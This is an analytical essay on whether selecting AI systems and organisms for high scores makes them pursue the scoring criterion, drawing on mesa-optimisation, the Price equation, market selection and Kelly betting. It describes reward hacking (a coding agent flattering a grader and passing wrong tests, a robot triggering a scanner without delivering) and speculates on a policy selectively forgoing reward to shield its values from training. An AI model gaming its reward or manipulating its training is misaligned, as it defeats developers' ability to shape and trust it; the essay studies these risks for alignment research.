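# Does selecting systems for good performance produce systems that pursue the selection criterion?

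## What is being inferred, and what would make it reassuring?

Selection by performance is any process that keeps, copies or strengthens some systems over others according to how well they score on a measure, called the selection criterion. Natural selection works this way on organisms, markets on firms, and machine learning on computer programs. When such a process produces a system that scores very well, people often conclude that the system is trying to score well: that animals try to spread their genes, that surviving firms try to maximise profit, or that an AI system trained on a reward wants the reward. Whether this conclusion follows matters a good deal in AI, because developers produce their systems by selection and would like to know in advance what those systems will pursue.

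The three core ingredients of natural selection are variation, heredity and differences in fitness (Godfrey-Smith 2007, *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*). Wolves differ in leg length, pups resemble their parents, and long-legged wolves catch more prey and leave more pups, so the next generation has slightly longer legs. This cycle, repeated often enough, may explain adaptation (*Natural Selection*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

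The criterion here is inclusive fitness, a quantity that the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964. An organism spreads its genes by helping relatives, who carry many of the same ones, as well as by reproducing. Inclusive fitness therefore adds up an organism's effects on its own reproduction and on that of others, weighting each effect by relatedness: one half for a full sibling, one eighth for a cousin. Extra offspring that result from help count towards the helper's inclusive fitness and not the recipient's, so that none is counted twice. Selection favours an act of help when $rb > c$, where $r$ is relatedness, $b$ the recipient's gain in offspring and $c$ the helper's loss. For example, it favours giving up one offspring so that a sister can raise three more, since half of three is more than one. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, says that inclusive fitness makes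 sense for an individual only if effects on reproduction simply add together and each depends on the helper's genes alone, which is roughly true when selection is weak in a particular way. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, describe it as a useful approximation that natural selection leads organisms to appear "as if" someone had designed them to maximise their fitness, but neither this claim nor Birch's is about what an organism wants.

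Nearly all modern machine learning uses gradient descent. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The training program measures the network's error, works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower it, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Flint's *The ground of optimization* gives an example with a single number. The square root of two can be found by using $(x^2-2)^2$ as the error and starting from the guess $x = 1$. The slope there is −4, so with a step size of 0.001 the guess rises to 1.004, and further steps bring it to 1.41421. Gradient descent involves no population of competing rivals, and commenters on the essay *Optimisation*, which contrasts selected behaviour with behaviour guided by prediction, disagree about whether it is selection at all. One reply is that it selects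 the small change with the best expected effect on the score from all those available. That is enough for the inference at issue, because the score determines which features of the network are strengthened or weakened.

Reinforcement learning applies the same machinery to action. A policy, usually a neural network, turns what the system observes into actions, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) assigns a number, the reward, to the resulting behaviour. In the method that *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) analyses, the training program moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that most steeply increases the average total reward $J$:

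$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \nabla J(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. In practice, whatever computation led to well-rewarded actions gains influence over later ones. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a circuit that makes a robot more likely to grab rubbish when rubbish is near. If grabbing earns reward in those situations, training strengthens the circuit, whether or not the circuit contains any notion of reward.

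Textbook language tends to hide the inference from how a system was selected to what it pursues. Murphy (2024) writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that "the goal of the agent is to choose a policy" that maximises expected reward. This is unobjectionable as a statement of the mathematical problem, but as a description of the trained network it assumes, without evidence, that the network has that goal.

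### Four steps and a missing premise

Written out in full, the inference runs as follows.

1. The system scores well on the criterion in conditions like those of selection.
2. The system is an optimiser: it compares possible actions or plans by how well they serve some goal, and acts on the result.
3. The goal it optimises is the criterion.
4. It will go on promoting the criterion in new conditions, unlike those in which it was selected.

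Selection acts on scores, so it gives direct evidence for the claim about performance and only indirect evidence for the other three. Each of those three can be false even if the claims before it are true. A system may score well by habit, without having a goal. It may have a stand-in goal, one that only went together with the criterion during selection. And a system whose goal is the criterion may still fail to promote it in an unfamiliar setting, because its beliefs about that setting are false or its skills do not carry over.

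In the reassuring version of the inference, builders can get an AI that pursues what they want by choosing the right criterion and selecting hard for it. Even if all four steps hold, however, they establish only that the system will pursue the criterion, which may capture the builders' intended goal badly. The reassuring version therefore needs a fifth premise, that the criterion matches the intended goal.

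That premise is hard to satisfy in ordinary cases. *The behavioral selection model* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another model. Suppose some of the tests are wrong. An agent that cares only about passing the correct tests will earn less reward than one that also passes the wrong tests and flatters the scoring model. Training then selects against the motivation the developers intended. The essay treats this as one factor rather than as decisive, since training seldom pushes behaviour all the way to the optimum. Still, selecting hard helps only once the criterion matches what the developers want. If the criterion is flawed, then the better the four steps hold, the more reliably the system pursues the wrong thing.

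### What counts as an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the modern framing of the problem. It distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what a process has optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap, for example, has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle, because a designer searched through possible caps for one that would, but it has no goal, because it does no searching itself.

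*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Good results alone don't make a system an optimiser. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from applying this definition twice, first to the learning algorithm and then to the network it produces. The learning algorithm is the base optimiser, and its criterion is the base objective. If the network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below"), or learned optimiser, and has its own mesa-objective, which no programmer wrote down. The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match what the programmers intend, and the inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective. A learned optimiser is robustly aligned if its goal agrees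 with the base objective across conditions, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree on past training data but differ elsewhere. The reassuring version assumes that selection pressure will solve the inner alignment problem, leaving people to solve the outer one.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with humans, who mostly do not aim to spread their genes even though natural selection produced them. They call the comparison only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. They also concede that, in their definition, they assume internal search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, when it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

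Flint instead defines an optimising system by its behaviour, as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points and keeps doing so when disturbed. A building site with its workers qualifies, because if someone removes a wall at night, the crew will have put it back by the next evening. A satellite does not, because it doesn't return to its orbit after being nudged off it. A tree qualifies, and so, weakly, does a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. This definition is easier to apply than the structural one because it doesn't require inspecting the system's internals, but it includes many things that don't compare options. Flint partly addresses this with a further property, retargetability. A robot has it because a small change to its memory can send it to a different destination, whereas no microscopic change to a ball in a valley will make it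 roll somewhere else.

A more permissive approach comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can legitimately ascribe beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. On that view, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) puts it, there is roughly no observer-independent truth about whether something is a goal-directed agent, and we can only ask how well that description fits. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify this idea. They take a candidate goal, model how agents at every level of competence would behave if they pursued it and were otherwise as random as possible, pick the model that best fits the observed behaviour, and measure how much better than chance it predicts that behaviour.

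MacDermott and colleagues' running example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model of its behaviour has an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so its goal-directedness with respect to cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum, 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the measure reflects how far behaviour departs from chance in either direction. They note that adding a sign would distinguish the two cases.

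Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such measures depend on how the goal is described. A mouse in a simple maze might want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and all three descriptions predict the same turns. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. This seems right for behaviour in one fixed environment, and the same difficulty affects the step from "has a goal" to "has the criterion as its goal". It is less clear that the objection holds in general. In a maze with cheese on the left and grain on the right, a mouse that wants cheese would go left, while one that wants any food may go either way. If two descriptions predict different actions in some situation, we can test them there, at least in principle.

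Demski's *Selection vs Control* draws a distinction that cuts across all these definitions, between processes that select and systems that steer. A selection process can try out many candidates, get feedback on each and keep the best, as natural selection and most optimisation algorithms do. A controller gets only one run, so a heat-seeking missile has to use its sensors to correct course in flight. Demski objects that the structural definition recognises only selection. A missile that tracks its target with a model of the world and a fixed steering formula, but no search, would have no goal under that definition, however persistently it followed the target. Thermostats and plants also steer without search. A chess program does both, since it gets one run at each game but chooses every move by searching through possible continuations.

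The objection has force, and is a reason not to require an explicitly stored objective. But the inference from selection needs more than steering, because its last step concerns new conditions, where a system can successfully pursue a goal only to the extent that it can work out which of the available actions would serve that goal. *Optimisation* draws the same distinction, between behaviour guided by predictions about an outcome, which tends to keep reaching the outcome in new settings, and behaviour that selection has merely shaped to reach it, which generalises poorly. The second step above therefore uses "optimiser" to mean a system that compares possible actions or plans by how well they serve a goal. This is close to the structural definition but leaves open how the system represents the goal.

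### A delivery robot

For concreteness, take a robot that carries parcels from a depot to a customer. Its owners want the customer to get the parcels. They train it by reinforcement learning, and the reward comes from a scanner beside the customer's door, which registers a parcel when it arrives. Throughout training the door is blue, no other door is, and the only way to set off the scanner is to bring a parcel to it. (Hubinger and colleagues have a simpler version, a maze in which every training door is red, so that "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward.)

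Here are four policies that training could produce, and what each would do after either of two changes. In the first, the customer paints the door green and a neighbour paints theirs blue. In the second, the door stays blue but a software update lets the robot trigger the scanner by radio without leaving the depot.

| Policy | In training | Door repainted | Scanner answers to radio |
|---|---|---|---|
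| Fixed habits ("forty metres, left, stop") | Full score | Drives the old route and delivers | Delivers as before |
| "Reach the blue door" | Full score | Takes the parcel to the neighbour | Delivers as before |
| "Get the parcel to the recipient" | Full score | Delivers | Delivers as before |
| "Make the scanner register" | Full score | Delivers | Sends the signal and leaves the parcel in the depot |

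Repainting the door exposes only the robot with the stand-in goal. The robot that runs on habit still succeeds, because it follows its route blindly whatever colour the door is, so its success is not evidence of a goal. If a skip blocked the pavement, the habit robot would fail, while a robot that plans could go round.

The radio signal is more of a problem for the reassuring version. Of the four robots, only the one whose goal is to make the scanner register pursues the criterion, and it is the only one that stops delivering. All four steps of the inference hold for it. The scanner keeps registering and the score stays perfect, but the customer gets nothing. The criterion no longer matches the owners' goal, though the match had looked perfect as long as only a parcel could set off the scanner.

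The robot that wants the parcel to reach the recipient does not pursue the criterion either. If the customer reaches for the parcel on the pavement, the robot hands it over and forgoes the scan. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of inner alignment because the robot's goal differs from the base objective, even though it is exactly the goal its owners intended. With this scanner, a proof that selection always installs its own criterion would be bad news, because it would rule out the robot the owners wanted.

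None of this shows up in the training record. As long as every action that brings a parcel to the blue door also brings it to the recipient and sets off the scanner, the measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives the same number for all three goals and for the robot that runs on habit. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on the coding agent, argues more generally that near-identical behaviour by AI systems in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it.

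## What does selection on a score guarantee about what survives?

Selection on a score guarantees that traits which go together with high scores become more common, unless something else changes them along the way. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, makes this exact. Suppose a population contains several types. Type $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the population, has a score $w_i$ (in biology, its fitness) and has some measurable trait $z_i$, such as leg length. A bar marks the population average and $\Delta$ the change from one round to the next. Then

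$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The first term is the contribution of selection. The covariance is positive if types with more of the trait tend to score higher, negative if they tend to score lower, and zero if there is no such tendency. The second term covers all other causes of change. $\Delta z_i$ is the difference in the trait between type $i$ and its descendants, which mutation or a change of diet might cause, and $\mathrm{E}$ averages these differences, giving more weight to types that left more descendants.

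*The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) illustrates the two terms with a shopper choosing among three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The shopper takes the best one, so average quality rises from 0.5 in the shop to 0.9 in the basket, and the whole gain of 0.4 is due to selection. If the shopper squeezes every apple first and each loses 0.05 in quality, selection still contributes 0.4 but the second term is −0.05, so average quality rises by 0.35.

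The Price equation follows from the definition of an average, so it holds for any two collections whose members can be matched as ancestors and descendants. Critics have called it a tautology for that reason. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, agrees but argues that restating a quantity in an equivalent form can still be informative, in this case by showing which part of a change is due to selection. Frank also grants that the equation alone can't track a population through many rounds, since that requires further assumptions about how scores and traits will change.

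The Price equation is true by definition, and the trait it tracks can be anything, including a motive. *The Price equation program* (2018) describes the common practice of assigning 1 to each individual of a given type and 0 to all others, so that the average is that type's share of the population. If we assign 1 to every system that pursues the selection criterion, selection raises the share of such systems only to the extent that pursuing the criterion goes together with outscoring the rivals actually present.

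### Three delivery robots

Take the delivery robot again, whose reward comes from a scanner beside a blue door. Suppose that obstacles sometimes block the pavement in training. Robots that run on fixed habits then succeed in 80% of runs. Robots that seek the blue door and robots that seek to set off the scanner can both plan a way round, and succeed in 90%. At the start, half of the robots run on habit, 30% seek the door and 20% seek the scanner. In each round the owners replace the whole fleet, copying each type in proportion to its score:

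$$q_i' = q_i\,\frac{w_i}{\bar w}$$

The average score is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.85$. The share of habit robots therefore falls from 0.5 to $0.5 \times 0.8 / 0.85 \approx 0.471$, and the other two shares rise from 0.3 to 0.318 and from 0.2 to 0.212.

| Type | Score | Start | After 1 round | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habits | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.471 | 0.235 | 0.003 |
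| Seeks the blue door | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.318 | 0.459 | 0.598 |
| Seeks to set off the scanner | 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.212 | 0.306 | 0.399 |

If the rounds are very short and each changes the shares very little, the rule becomes the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory:

$$\frac{dq_i}{dt} = q_i\,(w_i - \bar w)$$

Each type grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its score minus the average. Two types with equal scores grow or shrink at the same rate, so the ratio of door-seekers to scanner-seekers stays at 3 to 2 however long selection goes on.

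Only the scanner-seekers pursue the criterion. In the first round, the covariance between being a scanner-seeker and scoring well is 0.01, and dividing it by the average score of 0.85 gives the increase in their share, about 0.012. They gain because they outscore the habit robots; the door-seekers score as well as they do. Once the habit robots have gone, everyone scores 0.9, the covariance is zero, and selection no longer changes the mix of motives. The scanner-seekers end up as 40% of the fleet because they were 40% of the top scorers at the start. If they had started as 2% of the fleet and the door-seekers as 48%, they would have ended up as 4%.

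The same formula is Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, with the starting share as the prior probability and the score as the strength of the evidence. If two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, it doesn't change their relative probability. In the same way, selection can't change the relative shares of two motives that produce the same behaviour in every case that gets scored. *The behavioral selection model* draws this comparison for AI training, where the prior depends mostly on what the network does before reinforcement learning begins and how easily training can reach each motive from there. A scanner-seeking policy that training never reaches has, in effect, a starting share of zero.

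### From copying to gradient updates

Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single policy and has no fleet to copy from. In the basic policy-gradient method, the policy takes an action $a$ on observing $o$, receives a reward $R$, and the training program changes the parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the policy's probability of taking the action, and the gradient is the direction that increases the logarithm of this probability fastest. The baseline $b$ is usually an estimate of the average reward, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Actions that receive more reward than the baseline therefore become more likely, and the others become less likely. Averaged over many actions, these steps follow the gradient of expected total reward, as in the update rule given earlier.

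*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) compares training with the replicator equation in a toy model. A single policy contains several fixed component policies and picks one at random for each task. The chance of picking component $i$ is its share $q_i = e^{\eta_i} / \sum_j e^{\eta_j}$, and training can change only the numbers $\eta_i$. If training uses natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the parameters, the shares follow the replicator equation exactly. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) had found a matching equivalence for a policy that chooses among single actions.

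Ordinary gradient ascent gives something slightly different:

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = q_i\,(w_i - \bar w)$$

The extra factor $q_i$ makes training push harder on components that are already common. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every component scoring below the best still dies out. They also prove that the ratio among components tied for best is no longer fixed, and that whichever starts ahead keeps extending its lead.

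The effect is large in the robot example. If the three types are components of one policy, with the same shares and scores as before, the share of scanner-seeking first rises from 20% to about 28%, because habit's share is shrinking, and then starts to fall. By the time habit is down to 1%, door-seeking has 82% and scanner-seeking 17%. Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how far such a lead grows in general, but here door-seeking's share approaches 100%. The changes in the three $\eta$s add up to zero, so as the $\eta$ for habit falls without limit, at least one of the others must rise without limit. It can't be the $\eta$ for scanner-seeking, which has an upper limit because $e^{-\eta}$ for scanner-seeking exceeds $e^{-\eta}$ for door-seeking by a constant positive amount. The share of scanner-seeking, the component that pursues the criterion, therefore approaches zero, even though no other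 component ever scores higher.

This model has fixed components, while real training changes the components too. The result that equal scorers keep their ratio holds for copying in proportion to score, and it doesn't automatically carry over to gradient methods. If anything, the starting point matters more under ordinary gradients. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the same product of share and advantage for simple games. As a result, a rare option hardly grows even when it is the best one. The paper credits earlier work by Hennes and colleagues with an algorithm that avoids this loss of plasticity.

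Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, takes the comparison further and writes natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms in one form:

$$\Delta\theta = M f + b + \xi$$

The force $f$ is the slope of performance with respect to each trait or parameter. The matrix $M$ rescales the movement, $b$ collects biases such as momentum (a different quantity from the baseline above), and $\xi$ is noise. In natural selection, $M$ is the covariance of traits across the population, so evolution can move only in directions where organisms already vary. Plain gradient descent uses the same $M$ everywhere and computes the slope at a single point, without a population. Frank presents the law as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis. The law shows that gradient training can fairly be called selection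 on a score, but it can't show that natural selection and gradient training build similar motives, because it has no term for motives.

Evolution and gradient training also differ in what they reward. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so a useless trait can spread because its bearer also has a useful one. Some learning systems work the same way. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (Jung, Asnacios and colleagues, 2026) models simple robots that meet in pairs and compare rewards. The robot with the higher reward is more likely to act as teacher, and the other then overwrites its entire policy with the teacher's. A gradient update instead works parameter by parameter. If changing a parameter would not have changed the probability of the rewarded action, the update does not change it.

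How training responds to reward would matter to a system sophisticated enough to care about its own future. If training copies whole policies, a policy spreads best by earning as much reward as it can in every episode. If training strengthens the parts of a policy that were active when reward arrived, the policy might protect one of its values by earning reward when it acts on that value and forgoing reward otherwise, which would lower its total score.

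Under gradient training, selecting one behaviour can also select another if both depend on a common factor. To build such a case, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on transcripts of two characters answering multiple-choice questions. Alice answers correctly when the question carries the label A and refuses when it carries the label B, and Bob does the reverse. The same questions appear under both labels. Afterwards, the model spoke as each character about half the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on label-A questions only, rewarding correct answers regardless of which character gave them. The model came to speak as Alice in practically every reply. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B. Training on label B instead selected Bob and ruined performance on label A.

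In a variant, the characters had no names and differed in the language of their reasoning. The character that reasoned in Chinese answered correctly under label B and refused under label A. Reinforcement learning on label B raised the share of Chinese reasoning under that label from 42% to 97%, although the reward depended only on the final answer. Under label A, which was not used in this training, the share rose from 40% to 95% and accuracy dropped from 55% to 11%.

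Adding more cases to the training helped only with those cases. In another experiment, each character answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training on questions labelled 2025 and then on questions labelled 2026 fixed the refusals for each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout. Barzdukas and colleagues put these bundles of behaviour into the model themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces them. But they show that a reward can be correct on every case it covers and still select for refusal on the same questions in cases it doesn't cover.

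### Do surviving firms maximise profit?

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether market competition justifies the assumption that firms maximise profit. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) trace the argument to Armen Alchian, who wrote in 1950 that "realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success". In Alchian's account, firms that make money survive, whether they made it through reasoning or luck. They don't need to make the most profit possible, just as the fastest runner in a race wins "even if all the competitors loaf".

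In 1953 Milton Friedman went further, arguing that natural selection helps to validate the hypothesis that firms maximise profit. He reasoned that firms whose behaviour is consistent with maximising returns prosper and acquire the resources to expand, while other firms lose theirs. His claim is that surviving firms behave as if they maximised returns, whether or not any manager intends it. This covers only the first of the four steps set out earlier, and it still turned out to need several conditions.

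Starting in 1964, Sidney Winter modelled how selection could lead profit-maximising firms to dominate. In his model, firms fund their operations from retained earnings, so profit-maximisers grow fastest. Winter and Richard Nelson showed in 1982 that this works if prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology. But they warned that market conditions may change how decision rules rank by profitability. For example, a rule may be the most profitable when few firms use it, but not once many do and their output has pushed prices down. Tjalling Koopmans had objected in 1957 that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, economists should model the selection process itself, not just its supposed result.

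*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models firms that grow through retained earnings in a market where prices respond to what firms produce. Under reasonable conditions, only profit-maximising firms survive. Yet the economy as a whole need not behave like the textbook economy of profit-maximisers. As earnings shift between firms, output and prices shift too, which changes which firms are most profitable, and the economy can cycle for ever. It can even be inefficient, producing less than its resources allow.

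Under their survival condition, the market selects on each firm's marginal return on investment multiplied by its owner's discount factor, the weight the owner gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. For an owner with a discount factor of 0.95 whose firm returns 1.05 for every 1 invested, the product is 0.9975. For one with a discount factor of 0.98 and a return of only 1.021, it is slightly above 1. If these figures persist, the second owner drives out the first, who runs the more profitable firm but spends too much of the proceeds. So profit-maximisers are sure to win only against rivals who are no more patient than they are.

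Friedman's argument is weaker once firms can raise money from investors. If all investors have correct expectations, nobody funds a firm that fails to maximise profits, so there are no such firms for selection to eliminate. If some investors are wrong, a badly run firm can survive as long as its backers can fund it, and Blume and Easley give examples in which the backers' wealth grows.

### Betting and ruin

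Chance makes matters worse for anyone who pursues the criterion directly. Suppose a bettor can repeatedly stake any fraction $f$ of their wealth at even odds, with a 60% chance of winning each time. A win multiplies wealth by $1+f$ and a loss by $1-f$. Over many rounds about 60% are wins, so wealth grows at an average logarithmic rate of

$$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $0.6/(1+f) = 0.4/(1-f)$, so the best stake is $f = 0.2$. This is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. But expected wealth grows by a factor of $1 + 0.2f$ each round, which is largest when the bettor stakes everything.

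| Stake | Growth of expected wealth per round | Typical long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin at the first loss |

After 100 rounds with 60 wins, the bettor who stakes 20% has about 7.5 times the starting sum. The one who stakes 40% has lost about a fifth of it, despite a higher expected gain on every bet. For the bettor who stakes everything, expected wealth after only 20 rounds is 38 times the starting sum, but that average reflects a chance of about one in 27,000 of having a million times the starting sum and otherwise having nothing. Selection on a quantity can therefore eliminate those who try to maximise it. If bettors are selected by the wealth they hold, the one who tries hardest to maximise expected wealth is almost certain to be eliminated.

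This result depends on the bettors winning or losing together, or on there being few of them. If an enormous number of bettors staked everything on independent bets, the few winners would hold so much money that the all-in bettors as a group would outgrow everyone else for as long as any of them remained. Investors in one market don't make independent bets, because a single crash can hit everyone who made the same bet.

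Firms face a similar problem. Blume and Easley's 2007 survey describes a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) in which a firm maximises the expected present value of its dividends. Its best policy is to pay out everything above a certain level of retained earnings, so a long enough run of losses eventually exhausts what it has kept. The rules that give a firm the best chance of long-run survival hold back money that its owners would prefer to have.

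### Which traders does a market keep?

With real assets the odds are not fixed, because prices depend on what everybody else is buying. Blume and Easley extended the betting result to this case in 1992. They considered assets that each pay out in exactly one possible state of the world, and traders who follow fixed rules for how much to save and how to divide their savings. If one trader's rule gives a higher expected growth rate of wealth share than every other trader's, that trader eventually owns everything. One rule that achieves the highest rate is to save at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and to divide the savings among the assets in proportion to their true probabilities of paying out. The Kelly bettor's 20% stake is equivalent to dividing wealth this way. At even odds, it leaves 1.2 times the starting sum after a win and 0.8 times after a loss, as does putting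 60% of wealth on a win and 40% on a loss.

A trader with a different attitude to risk may follow another rule and still be rational, in the economist's sense of maximising expected utility with correct beliefs. Blume and Easley showed that such a trader can lose everything to traders whose rules no rational person would choose.

Later work found conditions under which markets do favour accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied traders who choose both their savings and their investments to maximise expected utility, given beliefs that may be false. In complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event, survival depends only on patience and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk. Among equally patient traders, those with correct beliefs survive and those with persistently wrong ones vanish. This happens because traders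 sell their claims on futures they consider impossible and buy more claims on the futures they expect, so someone who is wrong about which futures are possible ends up with no claim on the one that happens.

The market also selects among learners. Other things equal, it favours traders who update by Bayes' rule and whose prior includes the truth, especially those who started with fewer possibilities to consider. This is about as strong a guarantee as the literature offers, and it is about the survivors' beliefs. Traders' preferences don't affect whether they survive, except for how much they value the future.

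In incomplete markets, where people can't trade some of the risks they face, even the guarantee about beliefs can fail. Suppose some traders are irrationally optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Rational traders see that it is a poor investment and may save less and consume more. That choice best satisfies their preferences, but it steadily shrinks their share of wealth, and the optimists can end up owning the market.

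## When does selection produce a system that searches or plans?

In the market models, traders who follow fixed rules can drive out traders who carefully work out what is best for them. A system can therefore do well under selection without comparing its options. The second step of the inference, from scoring well to optimising anything at all, needs separate support, which can come from what the task requires and from examining the system's internals.

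Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, start from how work is divided between training and the trained system. Good behaviour in any environment requires a certain amount of choosing between better and worse responses. Training can do this choosing in advance, by tuning habits that the system then applies, or the system can do it at run time, by searching for a good action in the situation it faces.

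In noughts and crosses, a few simple rules give perfect play, so training for good play does not favour a system that searches. Chess also has fixed rules, but it has far too many positions to prepare for one by one, and the strongest chess programs of 2019 relied on a tree search that programmers had built in. Animals on the savanna keep meeting situations that none of their ancestors met, and an animal with a nervous system can work out a response on the spot. A plant's responses have to be tuned directly by evolution, and they stay simple because selection is divided among all the conditions the plant may face.

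Hubinger and colleagues put this into a toy model. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits and the environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response. It costs $f(x)$ bits to build a system that can do $x$ bits of search at run time. Training has to spread what is left over all $N$ situations, while run-time search applies in full to the situation at hand:

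$$\text{bits per situation} = \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 bits and the ability to do 20 bits of search uses 300 of them. With only one kind of situation, a system that relies purely on habit gets 1,000 bits and a searching system gets 720. With 100 kinds, the habit system gets 10 bits per kind and the searching system gets 27. The searching system does better when there are more than 15 kinds of situation, since 300/20 = 15.

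The model's most questionable assumption is that the situations have nothing in common. If one trick works in many of them, training can tune it once for all of them, and habits do better than the formula predicts. The model also assumes that search is about as hard to build in one environment as in another. But search only helps a system that can identify its options and predict their results, which is harder to learn in a varied environment.

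The system's design and training also matter. A table that stores a separate answer for every input will never search, however varied the task. A network needs enough capacity to represent a search, and it helps if it can store intermediate results and return to them. Training also has to be able to reach a search algorithm through small improvements, which may be difficult if a partial algorithm performs no better than none. A penalty on running time favours answers worked out in advance, and a built-in tree search leaves the network with less to gain from learning its own. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that training a system to predict people may produce search, because people plan and a system that can model their planning might reuse the same computation to plan for itself.

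### The compression argument and the cost of computing

Another argument for learned search is that a search program can be simpler than a list of memorised actions. For a long and complicated maze, a list of every turn takes up a lot of space, whereas a program that finds a path through any maze is fairly short. If training favours short descriptions, it might therefore produce a general maze-solver even when it uses only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues regard a learned optimiser as a compressed version of the policy it carries out, because training only has to specify how to search for good actions, not the actions themselves.

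*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* objects that description length ignores running time. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it until it happens to be in order, which for 20 items takes about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ shuffles on average. Programmers like short programs because they save programmers' time. Gradient descent instead adjusts a network of fixed size, with a fixed amount of computation for each output. The essay gives an example budget of 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Evaluating each candidate action uses part of this budget that might have gone into a better direct response, and the network gains little or nothing from a shorter description of its policy.

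Evolution is under more pressure than gradient descent to find compact solutions such as search, because it has to specify a brain through a genome, while gradient descent sets a network's parameters directly. Humans are therefore weaker evidence for learned search in neural networks than they may seem.

The objection has limits, some of which the essay acknowledges. It applies only to search that evaluates many candidates, and gradient descent may still favour systems that steer towards an outcome without this kind of search. The objection is also weak for tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where habits offer no shortcut. In the comments, John Wentworth defends a broader definition of search: any general method that takes in a problem and returns a good plan. People working on hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies and evaluate few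 complete solutions. If that counts as search, search need not take so much computation.

There is some evidence on how far reinforcement learning really favours simplicity. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, study an idealised Bayesian learner that trades off a policy's regret (how much reward it loses compared with the best policy) against its complexity. Their measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient, is low if many nearby settings of the parameters do almost as well. Suppose a simple policy loses $\delta G$ more reward per episode than a complex one, whose coefficient is higher by $\delta\lambda$. The learner prefers the simple policy until it has seen about $n^*$ episodes, where

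$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

If $\delta G$ is 0.1 and $\delta\lambda$ is 10, the switch comes after about 650 episodes.

Elliott and colleagues then used gradient-based reinforcement learning to train a neural network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese that was often in the top-left corner of a grid. In one run, the mouse at first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. The network's complexity rose sharply each time its regret dropped. So training favours simple policies, but enough of it can produce a complex policy if that policy gets more reward. However, this kind of simplicity is not the same as being a short program, and going straight to visible cheese takes no search.

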